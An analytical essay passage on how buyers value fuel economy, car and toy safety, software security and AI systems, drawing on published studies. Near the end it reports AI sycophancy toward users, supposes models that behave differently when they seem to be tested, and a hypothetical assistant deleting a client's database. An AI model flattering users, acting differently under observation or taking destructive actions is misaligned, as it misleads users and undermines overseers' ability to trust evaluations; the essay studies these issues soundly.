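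Differences among buyers can also bias the results. People who drive a lot tend to choose economical cars, so a study that gives everyone the same mileage misjudges the savings for both heavy and light users. Gillingham and Palmer cite simulations in which ignoring such differences makes buyers appear to undervalue savings when they do not. In the European data, the ratio was 0.89 when Grigolon and colleagues gave all drivers the same mileage, 0.77 when they let mileage vary, and 0.91 when they also let tastes for size, power and other features vary. The 0.77 estimate implies almost the same undervaluation as Allcott and Wozny reported.

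The estimates vary widely enough to support different conclusions about fuel-economy standards. Allcott quotes a 2007 review that concluded that stricter standards bring significant gains only if buyers perceive about a third of the benefits of fuel economy, or if the damage from carbon and oil dependence is much greater than mainstream estimates. Buyers of the Hyundai and Kia cars would meet the first condition, but most of the other buyers in the table would not.

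### Whether buyers lack the facts

Lack of information does not seem to be the only reason buyers undervalue energy savings. American law requires a fuel-economy label on every new car and an energy label on many appliances. The Hyundai and Kia buyers could see the corrected figures on dealers' lots and on car websites, yet their offers changed by much less than the extra fuel was worth.

Companies behave similarly when given the facts. Gillingham and Palmer describe a study by Anderson and Newell (2004) of manufacturing plants that received free energy audits. The plants carried out only about half of the recommended projects, even though the projects would have paid for themselves very quickly. Managers gave economic reasons for as many as 93 percent of the rejections, often that the project would have taken money or staff time from something else. They may have been right, since an auditor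 may count the price of a new motor but not the week an engineer spends fitting it. Either way, lack of awareness of the projects does not explain the rejections.

These cases are evidence against plain ignorance, but people may still have the information and not use it. The light-bulb experiment by Allcott and Taubinsky addresses this possibility more directly, because everyone read about running costs just before choosing again. After reviewing this kind of evidence, Allcott concluded that policies to correct buyers' mistakes may help in some cases, but that some existing ones may reach the wrong people or be too strong or too weak.

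Some of buyers' apparent neglect of fuel costs is only delay. Allcott and Wozny found that car prices reflected just 33 percent of the change in expected fuel costs when they compared consecutive months, but 86 percent when they compared six-month periods. Used-car prices seem to take up to half a year to adjust to news about petrol prices, so a researcher who looks only at monthly changes would mistake this delay for permanent indifference.

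Present bias, which Hausman's remark about the telescopic faculty seems to describe, is also a doubtful explanation for expensive purchases. Allcott points out that people who buy a house with a mortgage pay for both the house and its heating in the future, so present bias should not affect their choice between a draughty house and a well-insulated one. It could still affect someone who pays cash for a car or a light bulb.

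### Whether the savings are real

The strongest challenge to the idea of an energy-efficiency gap is that the promised savings may be too large. If so, buyers were right to offer less, and the ratio is low only because its denominator, the estimated savings, is too high. For example, anyone who discounted the Hyundai and Kia figures before the correction was closer to the truth than the official label.

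Gillingham and Palmer explain that engineers' estimates go wrong because engineers tend to assume perfect installation and maintenance, and may overlook how one improvement affects another. Efficient bulbs, for example, give off less heat, so the home needs slightly more heating in winter. In a randomised trial of home improvements in Florida, Dubin, Miedema and Chandran (1986) found that engineering simulations overstated the returns by 8 to 13 percent.

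An error of that size would not close most of the gaps in the table. If researchers had overstated the value of fuel savings by 13 percent, correcting the error would raise Allcott and Wozny's ratio from 0.76 to about 0.86. The overstatement would have to be about 32 percent to bring the ratio to 1. For Hyundai and Kia buyers, even at the top of the estimated range, the ratio would reach 1 only if the savings were worth 39 percent of what the researchers calculated. But a single trial from the 1980s, on houses in one warm state, is weak evidence about the size of such errors elsewhere.

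The engineering calculation leaves out other costs. Efficient lighting may give a less pleasant light, and an economical car may be smaller or slower. The buyer also has to find the product, check that it is reliable and arrange the installation. Suppose a new heating system saves $1,000 over its life, but choosing and fitting it takes $300 worth of the owner's time. A buyer who offers $700 has a ratio of 1, but a researcher who ignores the time would report 0.7.

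An efficient product that saves money on average can also be a bad deal for some buyers. Gillingham and Palmer give the example of an air conditioner for a summer home that the owner uses for a few weeks a year. A cheap, inefficient model is the right choice there, even if the efficient one pays off for the typical household.

Such differences are especially large for electric cars. Suppose an owner drives 12,000 miles a year. A petrol car that does 30 miles per gallon would cost her $1,400 a year in fuel at $3.50 a gallon. An electric car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile would need 3,600 kilowatt-hours. If she charges it at home for 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, she pays $540 and saves $860 a year. If she lives in a flat and has to use public chargers at 45 cents, she pays $1,620, which is $220 more than she would pay for petrol. A researcher who assumed that everyone charges at home would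 wrongly conclude that flat-dwellers are irrationally passing up savings.

Waiting can also be sensible. Nobody can take insulation out of a wall and sell it if energy prices fall, so a homeowner who is unsure about future prices may do better to wait until she knows more. Gillingham and Palmer cite models in which this raises the return a buyer should demand by four or five times. They also cite objections that the value of waiting may be too small to explain the very high discount rates researchers have found in many settings, and that the result does not hold when the buyer can choose among several products with different efficiencies. Waiting is also impractical for someone whose refrigerator has just broken down.

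People sometimes respond to lower running costs by using more energy (the rebound effect). A family that insulates its house may heat it to a higher temperature and so save less than engineers predicted. This reduces the benefit to the climate, but the family gains no less from the insulation, because they could have kept the old temperature and taken the full saving but preferred a warmer house. A researcher who counts only the fall in the family's bill will therefore understate the benefit and overstate the valuation ratio.

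Sometimes one person chooses the equipment and another pays the bill. A landlord who refuses to pay for insulation that would save his tenant $200 a year may be valuing his own benefit correctly, if the tenant cannot see how well insulated the flat is and won't pay more rent for it. This obstacle to saving energy is a lemons problem rather than a misjudgement by the landlord. Gillingham and Palmer report that studies measuring such effects in housing found fairly small losses.

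### Why safety is harder to measure

Much of the energy evidence depends on conditions that do not hold for safety. An owner who expected to save $360 a year and saves only $200 can find out from her fuel bills and choose differently next time, but the owner of a car with weak crash protection usually gets no sign of it.

The best evidence on how buyers value fuel economy comes from changes in petrol prices. These happen for reasons unrelated to any particular car, so researchers can see how much buyers adjust. Researchers studying safety have no equivalent, because the probability of a crash or a house fire does not rise by a third in one year and fall back the next, and buyers do not see it displayed on the street as they do petrol prices.

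The denominator is also less certain for safety than for fuel. Plausible changes in the assumptions moved the fuel ratio in the first example from 0.57 to 1.12, and a safety estimate requires further assumptions about the odds of an accident and the value of avoiding an injury.

A figure such as 0.76 also cannot substitute for the missing estimate. Safety is less visible than fuel economy, which should lower the ratio, but some buyers greatly overweight rare disasters, which raises it. Fuel savings involve no such rare event, so studies of them cannot show which effect is larger.

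The Hyundai and Kia case is the closest parallel, because buyers had to respond to an official figure about something they could not see in the showroom, much as they do with a crash-test score. But drivers can check a fuel-economy label by dividing the miles they have driven by the gallons they have bought, and they have no comparable way to check a crash-test score.

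## What purchases of safer cars, goods and software show

Unlike fuel, the risk of dying in a crash has no posted price, so economists have to estimate one. They take what people pay for a small reduction in the chance of death and scale it up to a value for one life. They then compare that value with the payment people accept for taking similar risks elsewhere.

### Turning a premium into a value per life

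Take an air bag on the driver's side. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that it prevented about 20 driver deaths a year for every million vehicles. In a car with ten years left on the road, it therefore lowers the chance of such a death by 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. Suppose buyers pay $1,800 more for the car because it has the air bag:

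$1,800 ÷ (200 ÷ 1,000,000) = $9 million

Together, 5,000 buyers would pay $9 million and could expect one fewer death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small payments for small cuts in risk, not an amount that anyone would accept in exchange for dying.

The $1,800 is the numerator of the valuation ratio. The denominator is what a 1 in 5,000 cut in risk is worth to the buyer, which economists usually infer from wages. If a job pays $500 a year more than a similar one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, the workers who take it value a statistical life at $5 million. At that value, the air bag is worth $1,000, and the buyer who pays $1,800 has a ratio of 1.8.

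Other choices give other standards. The table sets the same buyer against several that Rohlfs and colleagues list.

| Source of the comparison value | Value per life, 2010 dollars | Ratio for the air bag buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 review, mainly of wages in risky jobs | $5.0–11.7 million | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| 2002 review of wages in risky jobs | $2.0–3.3 million | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| 2012 study of workers who moved between safe and risky jobs | $6.5–8.2 million | 1.1 to 1.4 |
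| State politicians' decisions on speed limits | $2.1 million | 4.3 |

The speed-limit figure is based on the tradeoff between deaths and the time saved by faster driving, and on the assumption that politicians did what the typical voter wanted. Another study of job changers produced negative values, which would mean that workers accepted lower pay for more dangerous jobs. That result probably reflects problems with the data more than workers' preferences.

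A ratio of 1 is also weaker evidence here than it is for fuel that buyers value the benefit correctly. Saved petrol is worth its price, whatever buyers think. The value of a safer car is estimated from workers' choices about dangerous jobs, so if workers and car buyers both neglect small risks, the ratio can be 1 even though buyers undervalue safety. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than the average driver, which would make the wage benchmark too low.

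An air bag prevents injuries as well as deaths, so attributing the whole $1,800 to preventing deaths overstates what buyers pay for survival. Discounting, by contrast, raises the estimate. At 6 percent a year, ten years of protection are worth only about as much as 7.4 years of immediate protection, so the $9 million becomes about $12 million.

### What car buyers paid for protection

In *Rates of time preference and consumer valuations of automobile safety*, Dreyfus and Viscusi (1995) used data on almost 3,000 American households from a government survey of energy use. They estimated how much each feature added to the price of the households' cars, allowing for the fact that safety and fuel savings arrive over many years. Their estimates implied a value per life of $2.6 million to $3.7 million, within the range that researchers had found in the labour market.

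The buyers seemed to discount future benefits at 11 to 17 percent a year, a range that included the going rate on car loans in 1988. As with fuel, the conclusion depends on whether a loan rate is the right standard. For a feature that protects evenly over ten years, a buyer who discounts at 14 percent would pay about 71 percent of what a buyer who discounts at 6 percent would pay. The study also has the same weakness as the early fuel research, because it compared different models, and a safer car is often also bigger or better made.

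Rohlfs and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the American rules on air bags. A 1991 law required driver's-side air bags in all new cars by the 1996 model year and passenger-side ones a year later. Each model either had air bags as standard or did not have them, so the researchers could compare used cars of the same model built just before and just after the change. Other features and the kinds of owner generally did not change at the same time.

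Their method also let them see how much buyers differed in what they would pay for air bags. When few cars have air bags, only the buyers who value them most get one, and the premium reflects what those buyers will pay. As more cars have them, sellers have to attract buyers who value them less, so the premium falls. The premium in the year when half of all cars sold have an air bag is therefore roughly what the median buyer will pay.

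In 1991 the premium for a driver's air bag was between $2,000 and $8,000 in 2010 dollars, depending on the estimate. The upper figure is hard to believe, since the average car in the data cost about $13,000. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year and was negative by the early 2000s. For the median buyer, Rohlfs and colleagues put the value per life at $6.6 million to $13 million, slightly above the 1993 range for jobs. For the buyer at the 25th percentile of willingness to pay, most of the estimates were negative.

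Buyers might place a negative value on air bags, even though air bags save lives, if they think the devices could kill them. In 1996 and 1997, the news media reported that air bags could endanger young children and short drivers. In a 1997 survey, 26 percent of people said their opinion of air bags had worsened over the previous three years, while about 19 percent said it had improved. Some buyers who avoided air bags had misjudged them, but a short driver who sat close to the wheel may have had good reason to avoid them.

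The bad news also complicates the method, which assumes that opinions stayed the same and that the premium fell because later buyers were less keen. Part of the fall may instead be due to people changing their minds. The estimates are imprecise too. Only two of the four figures for the middle buyer were statistically significant at the usual level, and the average over all the years showed no price increase when air bags arrived.

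Buyers valued a passenger's air bag about as highly as a driver's, although it prevented only about a fifth as many deaths. At the middle of the market, this implies a value per life of $15 million to $115 million. Rohlfs and colleagues suggest that buyers relied on general figures or gut feeling, or wanted to protect family members equally. Buying for the last reason would not be a mistake. Passenger air bags prevent fewer deaths partly because the seat is often empty, but a parent who drives a child to school every day benefits more from one than the average owner.

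*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that carmakers offered air bags mainly because customers would pay for them, and that customers would pay more as they heard from the media and friends how air bags had worked in real crashes. An owner could not learn this alone, because his own air bag would probably never open. In surveys consistent with this account, the share of people who said they would pay $500 for an air bag rose from 29 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 1992.

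Regulation still contributed to the spread of air bags. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would fit them across its range and said the rules were the main reason, while Ford and General Motors claimed that customers would not pay for them. Buyers could learn from real crashes only after enough cars had air bags, and the rules helped increase that number.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

Carmakers had said for decades that customers would not pay for safety, and their favourite evidence was Ford's 1956 safety campaign. The Henry Ford museum's page on one of the campaign's advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, gives the usual account that the campaign did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell."

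In *Seat Belts*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) re-examined Ford's sales figures. Ford had given its new cars stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to yield in a crash and a rear-view mirror backed with plastic to make broken glass less likely to fly out. Buyers could add dashboard padding for $16 and a fitted pair of front seat belts for about $30. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. By March 1956 it had switched to advertising styling and performance.

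The campaign coincided with a bad year for the whole industry. Ronan's totals are inconsistent, with one set implying a drop of about 15 percent and another giving 26.6 percent, so market shares are a safer guide. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956. GM's stayed at 50.8 percent, even though it had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had hardly changed its cars.

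These figures contradict the claim that safety drove customers away, but they do not show that it attracted many, since a gain of 0.8 points could easily have come from a larger advertising budget or from Chrysler's losses. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars, but they were judging their own work.

The options buyers ordered are better evidence. Ford reported that 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding. Only 4 percent had ordered power steering, 6 percent tinted glass and 25 percent an automatic transmission in the first year each was offered. Those options probably cost more than the $16 padding, which makes the padding look more popular by comparison. Ronan gives two figures for the share of buyers who ordered seat belts, one in seven and 11.2 percent. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that the company had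 suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers stocked. Some people who wanted belts may therefore have gone without.

At least six in seven buyers did not get seat belts, although Ford believed that belts in every vehicle would halve the 40,000 annual road deaths. Many drivers believed that a belt would trap them if the car caught fire or went into water, and that being thrown clear would save them. Researchers at Cornell University found that fires followed 0.2 percent of injury accidents and submersion 0.3 percent, while being thrown out more than doubled the risk of serious injury. The low demand looks like severe undervaluation of safety, but a driver who thought belts made him less safe would not have wanted one at any price, however much he valued his life.

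Others had good reason to be suspicious. Car belts had no agreed standard, and shoppers could not judge one by looking at it. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956, 26 failed, including some that carmakers sold as optional equipment. A motorist who picked a tested brand at random had a one in three chance of getting a sound belt. As in the boiler market, her sensible offer was $10 if she would have paid $30 for a belt she knew to be good and thought the others worthless. That was about the average price of a belt without fitting.

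Two surveys of the time also suggest that people give safety less weight when they buy a car than when they talk about buying one. At the Chicago motor show, 31 percent of people who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Among people who had bought one, 14 percent did.

People who buy a seat belt are protected only if they wear it. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, reported that fewer than 20 percent of people in cars used seat belts, although studies had shown them to be highly effective. Most cars already had belts by then, and wearing one took a few seconds and caused some discomfort.

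The method for premiums also works for time. Suppose a seat belt cuts a driver's risk of death by 50 in a million a year, and fastening and unfastening it takes four seconds on each of 1,500 trips. That is 100 minutes a year, worth $25 to someone who values his time at $15 an hour. If the time is his only reason for refusing, he acts as if his life were worth less than $500,000, which is far below any of the values in the table. If he would also pay $400 a year to avoid the discomfort of wearing the belt, the figure rises to $8.5 million and refusing may not be a mistake, but researchers find discomfort much harder to measure than time.

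### How sales respond to crash-test ratings

In a 2010 poll, 86 percent of American drivers called safety a very important consideration in buying a vehicle, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-founded non-profit that publishes crash-test ratings. Its president summed up the sales record as "Safety sells," contradicting the old industry slogan that it doesn't.

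In May 2013 the IIHS published results from a new kind of frontal test for small sport utility vehicles. It gave the Subaru Forester its highest award and the Jeep Patriot its lowest rating, "poor". Over the following two months, an IIHS researcher surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships (Cicchino 2013, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*). The managers reported that Forester sales had risen 14 percent and sales of all Subarus 11 percent, while Patriot sales had fallen 2 percent, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*.

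The worst possible rating seems to have hardly hurt Jeep. Buyers may not have heard about it, since dealers have good reason to advertise an award but none to mention a failure. However, the figures are dealers' reports covering only a few weeks, from a survey by the organisation that issued the ratings. The large rise across all Subaru models also suggests that something besides the Forester's result was helping the brand.

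Duong and Scott (2025) made a cleaner comparison in a conference draft, *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* The IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to models that do well enough in a set of tests, and it changes the requirements from year to year. For example, one test did not count towards the award in 2018, but a car needed at least an "acceptable" result in it in 2019. A car with a weaker result could have won the award in 2018 and missed it in 2019 without becoming less safe. Using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, Duong and Scott compared models with the same test results that won or missed the award because of such changes.

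The award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent, enough to raise a 0.6 percent market share to 0.66 percent. When the researchers applied the requirements of earlier years, which should not have affected current sales, they found no significant effect. They point out that manufacturers and dealers promote the award, so the 11 percent does not purely reflect how buyers respond to the information.

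This result shows that buyers care enough about safety to let it change which car they choose. But the test results were public, so a buyer who had read them would have learned nothing more about the car's protection from the award. The effect comes from buyers who noticed the award but not the tests behind it, much as Hsee's students needed help to judge a distortion figure.

Whether 11 percent is too much or too little depends on how many deaths the award-winning cars prevent. Duong and Scott estimated that the risk of a fatality in a two-vehicle collision was 0.18 percentage points lower for winning models, but the average risk was only 0.11 percent. That implies a reduction of about 160 percent, which is impossible. The estimate suggests that the winners are safer, but it can't be used to calculate a value per life.

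The ratings also leave out weight, which buyers can see for themselves. Frontal tests simulate a collision between two vehicles of equal weight, so a small car that wins the award may protect its driver less than a large one that misses it. Duong and Scott found that buyers prefer heavier vehicles. Weight protects the people inside but endangers those in the other vehicle. An extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31 percent, and an earlier study they cite put it at 47 percent. Some of the money that buyers spend on safety therefore only moves the danger to someone else, and a ratio near 1 for such purchases is weak evidence that the roads become safer.

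### Bad news about toys

Awards tell buyers which products did well. Recalls tell them only that something did badly, and usually after the shops have removed it. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before, most of them for lead in the paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied what happened to sales of toys for babies and young children that Christmas. (The published version, Freedman and colleagues (2012), counts 212 recalls.)

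Lead paint is close to a pure credence attribute, because parents cannot see it and any damage to a child appears slowly and could have other causes. Recalled toys are no longer on sale, so a change in sales of the remaining toys shows what parents inferred about the safety of those toys.

Toy buyers inferred a lot about other toys from the 2007 recalls. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 percent fewer toys in the 2007 Christmas season than in the 2005 season. At companies with recalls, sales of the type of toy involved fell by about 30 percent more than sales of their other types, which held up and did better than those of rivals without recalls. Mattel had 12 recalls, yet its sales fell by 18 percent, less than the 25 percent drop across the market (both figures adjust for sales earlier in the year).

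Freedman and colleagues could not tell whether parents thought Mattel's other toys were safe or did not know which brands, such as Fisher-Price, belonged to Mattel. Well-known characters made it harder to know which company made a toy. After the toy company RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys in June and another 200,000 in September, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5 percent, and other companies' sales of similar Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9 percent. After Mattel recalled figures of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53 percent, but other companies' sales of different kinds of Dora toys rose by over 40 percent.

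A parent who avoids every Thomas train because RC2 used lead paint is making a reasonable guess if all the trains come from similar factories. The recalls concerned a practice common in the industry, since almost all the toys came from China. But avoiding every train still penalises a maker that tested its paint, just as offering a price based on average safety penalises the maker of a safe boiler.

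News coverage seems to have mattered more than the danger itself. Freedman and colleagues counted newspaper articles in the 30 days after each recall. Recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect on sales. After recalls with more than 100, sales of the affected type of toy fell by roughly a third, or by about half if the recall was for lead. However, all the most heavily covered recalls in this analysis involved Mattel, so the effect of publicity is hard to separate from any effect specific to that company.

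The 25 percent figure is the least secure of these results because the scare reached every toy, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Without the adjustment for sales earlier in the year, the market fell by only about 13 percent between the Christmases of 2006 and 2007. Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by 43 percent, which is evidence against a general slump in spending, although some parents may simply have bought video games instead of toys. Spending on toys fell by less than the number sold, which suggests that parents moved to more expensive ones, perhaps hoping that a higher price meant safer paint.

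These figures cannot be converted into a valuation ratio. Freedman and colleagues wanted to estimate what parents paid to avoid lead by comparing Chinese toys with toys from other countries, but their data contained too few toys made elsewhere. The large drop in sales does not prove that parents valued safety properly, because it came only after the regulator's announcements. By then, 78 percent of the recalled toys were no longer on sale, so many parents had already bought them at full price.

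Car recalls have had similar effects. Freedman and colleagues cite research from the early 1980s in which a recall reduced sales of the recalled model and of similar-sized cars from other manufacturers, but not of other cars from the same manufacturer. In a 1988 study, however, airline crashes seemed to have little or no effect on demand for flights. Passengers may reason that one crash is weak evidence about the risk of the next flight, whereas a faulty component or a batch of lead paint probably affects many products.

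### What buyers had to go on

Only the air bag and car-price studies give values per life that we can compare with those from jobs, and in both the typical buyer's value was close to the job-based values. These buyers had unusually good information. Between 1990 and 2000, three national publications printed 318 articles that mentioned both air bags and risk, and many included estimates of how many lives air bags saved. A buyer also needed to check only whether the car had an air bag.

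The same coverage left a large minority unwilling to pay anything. As in the insurance experiments, the middle buyer's value is near the benchmark, but two groups are far from it. Facts about the average driver may also fail to persuade people who think they are above average. In a national survey in 1998 and 1999, 41 percent of Americans rated their risk of dying in a car accident as lower than average and only 17 percent as higher.

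Buyers with worse information relied on whatever was simplest. In 1956, car buyers had advertisements and rumours about seat belts, and most did without them. Buyers in the 2010s responded to a badge, although they had detailed test results. In 2007, toy buyers had headlines and cut back on toys that nobody had criticised. In all three cases, buyers' responses depended on how easily a message reached them, and only loosely on how much danger there was.

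### Software and the buyer who sees only a claim

Software security is harder to buy than safety in cars or other goods, because attackers look for weaknesses. Faulty boilers fail at random, so testers can learn how often by running enough of them. An attacker who finds one way into a program can use it repeatedly, so a failure rate measured before the search began does not predict what happens afterwards.

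Suppose an internet-connected camera has 100 security flaws, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw in a week. He has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in the first week. If the maker removes 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to about 10 percent, but over a year he still has a 99.5 percent chance of finding one. Even with a single flaw left, his chance over a year is about 41 percent.

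A buyer who expects a determined attacker is therefore right to pay little for the removal of the first 90 flaws, even if the maker spent heavily on it. The same work is worth a lot to a buyer whose attackers will give up after a week. The benefit depends on how determined the attackers are, which neither the buyer nor the maker knows and which can change as soon as a product becomes popular.

The buyer also cannot see the flaws. Any maker can print "secure" on a camera's box, and a camera that has leaked pictures for a year looks the same as one that has not. An official label may help buyers check, but only for flaws its testers thought to look for. A good test result at the time of sale is also weak evidence that the maker will still be fixing new flaws three years later, so the buyer is partly paying for a promise of future fixes.

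These features also rule out the method used for air bags. Rohlfs and colleagues could compare deaths in cars with and without air bags because air bags do not cause more crashes. A researcher who found fewer break-ins among expensive cameras would not know whether those cameras were harder to break into or whether attackers had preferred the cheap ones because there were more of them. Researchers can survey people about what they would pay for a secure camera, but the answers have the same weaknesses as the estimate of $11.20 a month for keeping humans out of AI conversations.

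Much of the harm also falls on strangers. An attacker may use a hijacked camera to flood a website with traffic while the camera still works normally for its owner. If the attack costs the owner $5 and the website $50, an owner who will pay only $5 for better security has a valuation ratio of 1.

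## What buyers of AI systems see and choose

Any customer can judge some properties of an AI system in a few minutes, but even its maker can only partly measure others. The table sorts the main properties by who can check them.

| Property | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Price, speed and refusals | Anyone | Read the price list and use the system |
| Error rate on the buyer's own tasks | A careful business | Run the system on past cases with known answers |
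| Handling of the customer's data | Mostly the supplier | Outsiders can read the promise but can't watch the practice |
| Resistance to misuse | Specialists, in part | Try to get harmful help out of the system |
| Behaviour when nobody is watching | Specialists, in part | Run long trials that resemble real use |

Suppose a business wants a system to read invoices. It tests two systems on 500 old invoices, and one gets 10 wrong while the other gets 30 wrong. The first system's true error rate is probably between 1 and 3.6 percent, and the second's between 4 and 8.5 percent, so the business can choose with some confidence. But if the first system also pays a fraudulent invoice once in every 10,000 invoices, the test has only about a 5 percent chance of revealing it.

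Resistance to misuse, like the security of the internet-connected camera, is hard to check. A specialist can prove that a model's safeguards can fail by getting past them, but an unsuccessful attempt shows only that they held against that specialist in the time available. Behaviour when nobody is watching is harder still to check, because testing a model means observing it. If a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

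Buyers do use information when they have it. In the simulated AI market, people who could identify the good systems almost always picked one when they delegated. But many people who use an AI system never choose one, because a bank or a shop has chosen for them. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, American laws generally require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not who built the model or which country the model runs in.

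### Pinning a failure on a supplier

If an AI assistant can't fix a bug in a client's program, a rival supplier can run its own model on the program that afternoon and show the client a working fix. The client can then switch, and the rival wins the sale because its model was better.

Now suppose the assistant deletes the client's database, which it does once in 10,000 jobs and the rival's model does once in 100,000. The client would learn almost nothing from running the same job on the rival's model, because the first model would also get through a second attempt 99.99 percent of the time. As with the boilers, the client would need a very long accident-free record, about 32,700 jobs on the rival's model, to move from even odds to 95 percent confidence that it was safer. The client also may not be able to try again elsewhere, as it could with the bug, because the data may be gone.

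A client whose AI assistant deletes a database knows which supplier sold it the assistant, but can't tell whether another supplier's would have done the same. The client may conclude that AI agents in general sometimes delete databases and use all of them less, so safer suppliers lose business too. Toymakers with no recalls lost sales in the same way in 2007. This spillover reduces each supplier's reward for being safer than its rivals.

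The argument applies only to rare failures. A supplier can easily show that its model answers a harmless question that a rival's model refuses, so customers compare suppliers on unnecessary refusals. A safety improvement that reduces those refusals looks to customers like a gain in capability.

### Preferring a flatterer

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, does not fit neatly into the table. It appears on screen in every conversation, so anyone should be able to notice it, but experiments suggest that users like it and often do not recognise it.

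*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, each participant imagined being in one of four quarrels taken from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, the forum's readers had judged the asker to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the asker. Each participant read one reply, which either took the asker's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

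In those live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable (described in an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). The table shows how people's answers differed when the chatbot took their side, compared with when it criticised them. The first column comes from one of the two experiments with imagined quarrels.

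| Answer | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

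People's preference for the flattering chatbot was fairly mild. In the live chats, they rated its quality 9 percent higher than the critical chatbot's, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. This implies that the critical chatbot scored about 5, so people still thought its advice was good after eight rounds of hearing that they had behaved badly.

The comparison also makes it hard to tell whether people liked flattery or disliked condemnation, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers left one out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, they deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels, so the critical chatbot may have been as wrong as the flattering one. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, if the forum's readers judged them correctly.

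Participants did not seem to notice the flattery, and described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People thought less of a reply when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the flattery affected their judgment just as much. Someone who can't recognise flattery can't choose a less flattering product, even if they would prefer one.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 commercial and open models between March and August 2025. They gave the models 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figure may not describe the assistants people use now.

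### Training on what people like

*PRISM-X* shows how people's liking for flattery can end up in a product. In 2023, 1,500 people rated replies from AI models. The researchers used those ratings to fine-tune a small open model from Meta, which means adjusting it to produce more of what people rated highly. They made one version from everyone's ratings and another that also adapted to each person's own. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to both versions, to the original model and to a model that was only given a description of the user.

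Each person talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, on four topics that included a controversial subject and their own emotional wellbeing. After seeing one reply from each, they chose the personally tuned model 31.8 percent of the time and the generally tuned one 28.5 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. After longer conversations, they rated the tuned models about four to six points higher than the original on a 100-point scale.

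An automated grader scored the tuned models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. They were also more inclined to act like a friend, gave longer answers and made more specific suggestions. Among replies of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a 2.25-point higher preference rating, and each extra point of specificity with a 4.88-point higher rating.

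Flattery seems to account for only a small part of the tuned models' appeal. Half a point of sycophancy times 2.25 is about one point of the roughly seven-point gap between the tuned and untuned models. The gain in specificity accounts for about two points. These are correlations, and people may also have liked something about the flattering replies that the grader did not score.

Participants also made hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription to each model, and bid 43 cents more for the personally tuned model than for the original. If the bids rose in step with the ratings, the added flattery was worth about 8 cents a week to them. The bids covered the whole model, including its flattery, useful detail and longer answers.

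Both experiments measured how much people like a trait that may harm them, not what they would pay for safety. That preference bears on the valuation ratio only if the harm is also given a value. Suppose an honest assistant would spare a user quarrels that cost him $5 a month, and he would pay $1 a month more for a flattering one. His ratio for honesty is then −0.2, because he would pay to avoid something that benefits him. But if he wants comfort after a bad day and knows that the chatbot will side with him, the comfort is a real benefit and the $1 may be well spent. Testing for undervaluation would require an estimate of the harm and a real price, and neither study had both.

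### What users say they would pay for privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a choice experiment that estimates how much users would pay for individual protections. Jennifer Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and published the results in July. These users would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans from reading their conversations, almost four times the $2.97 they would pay to keep those conversations out of training.

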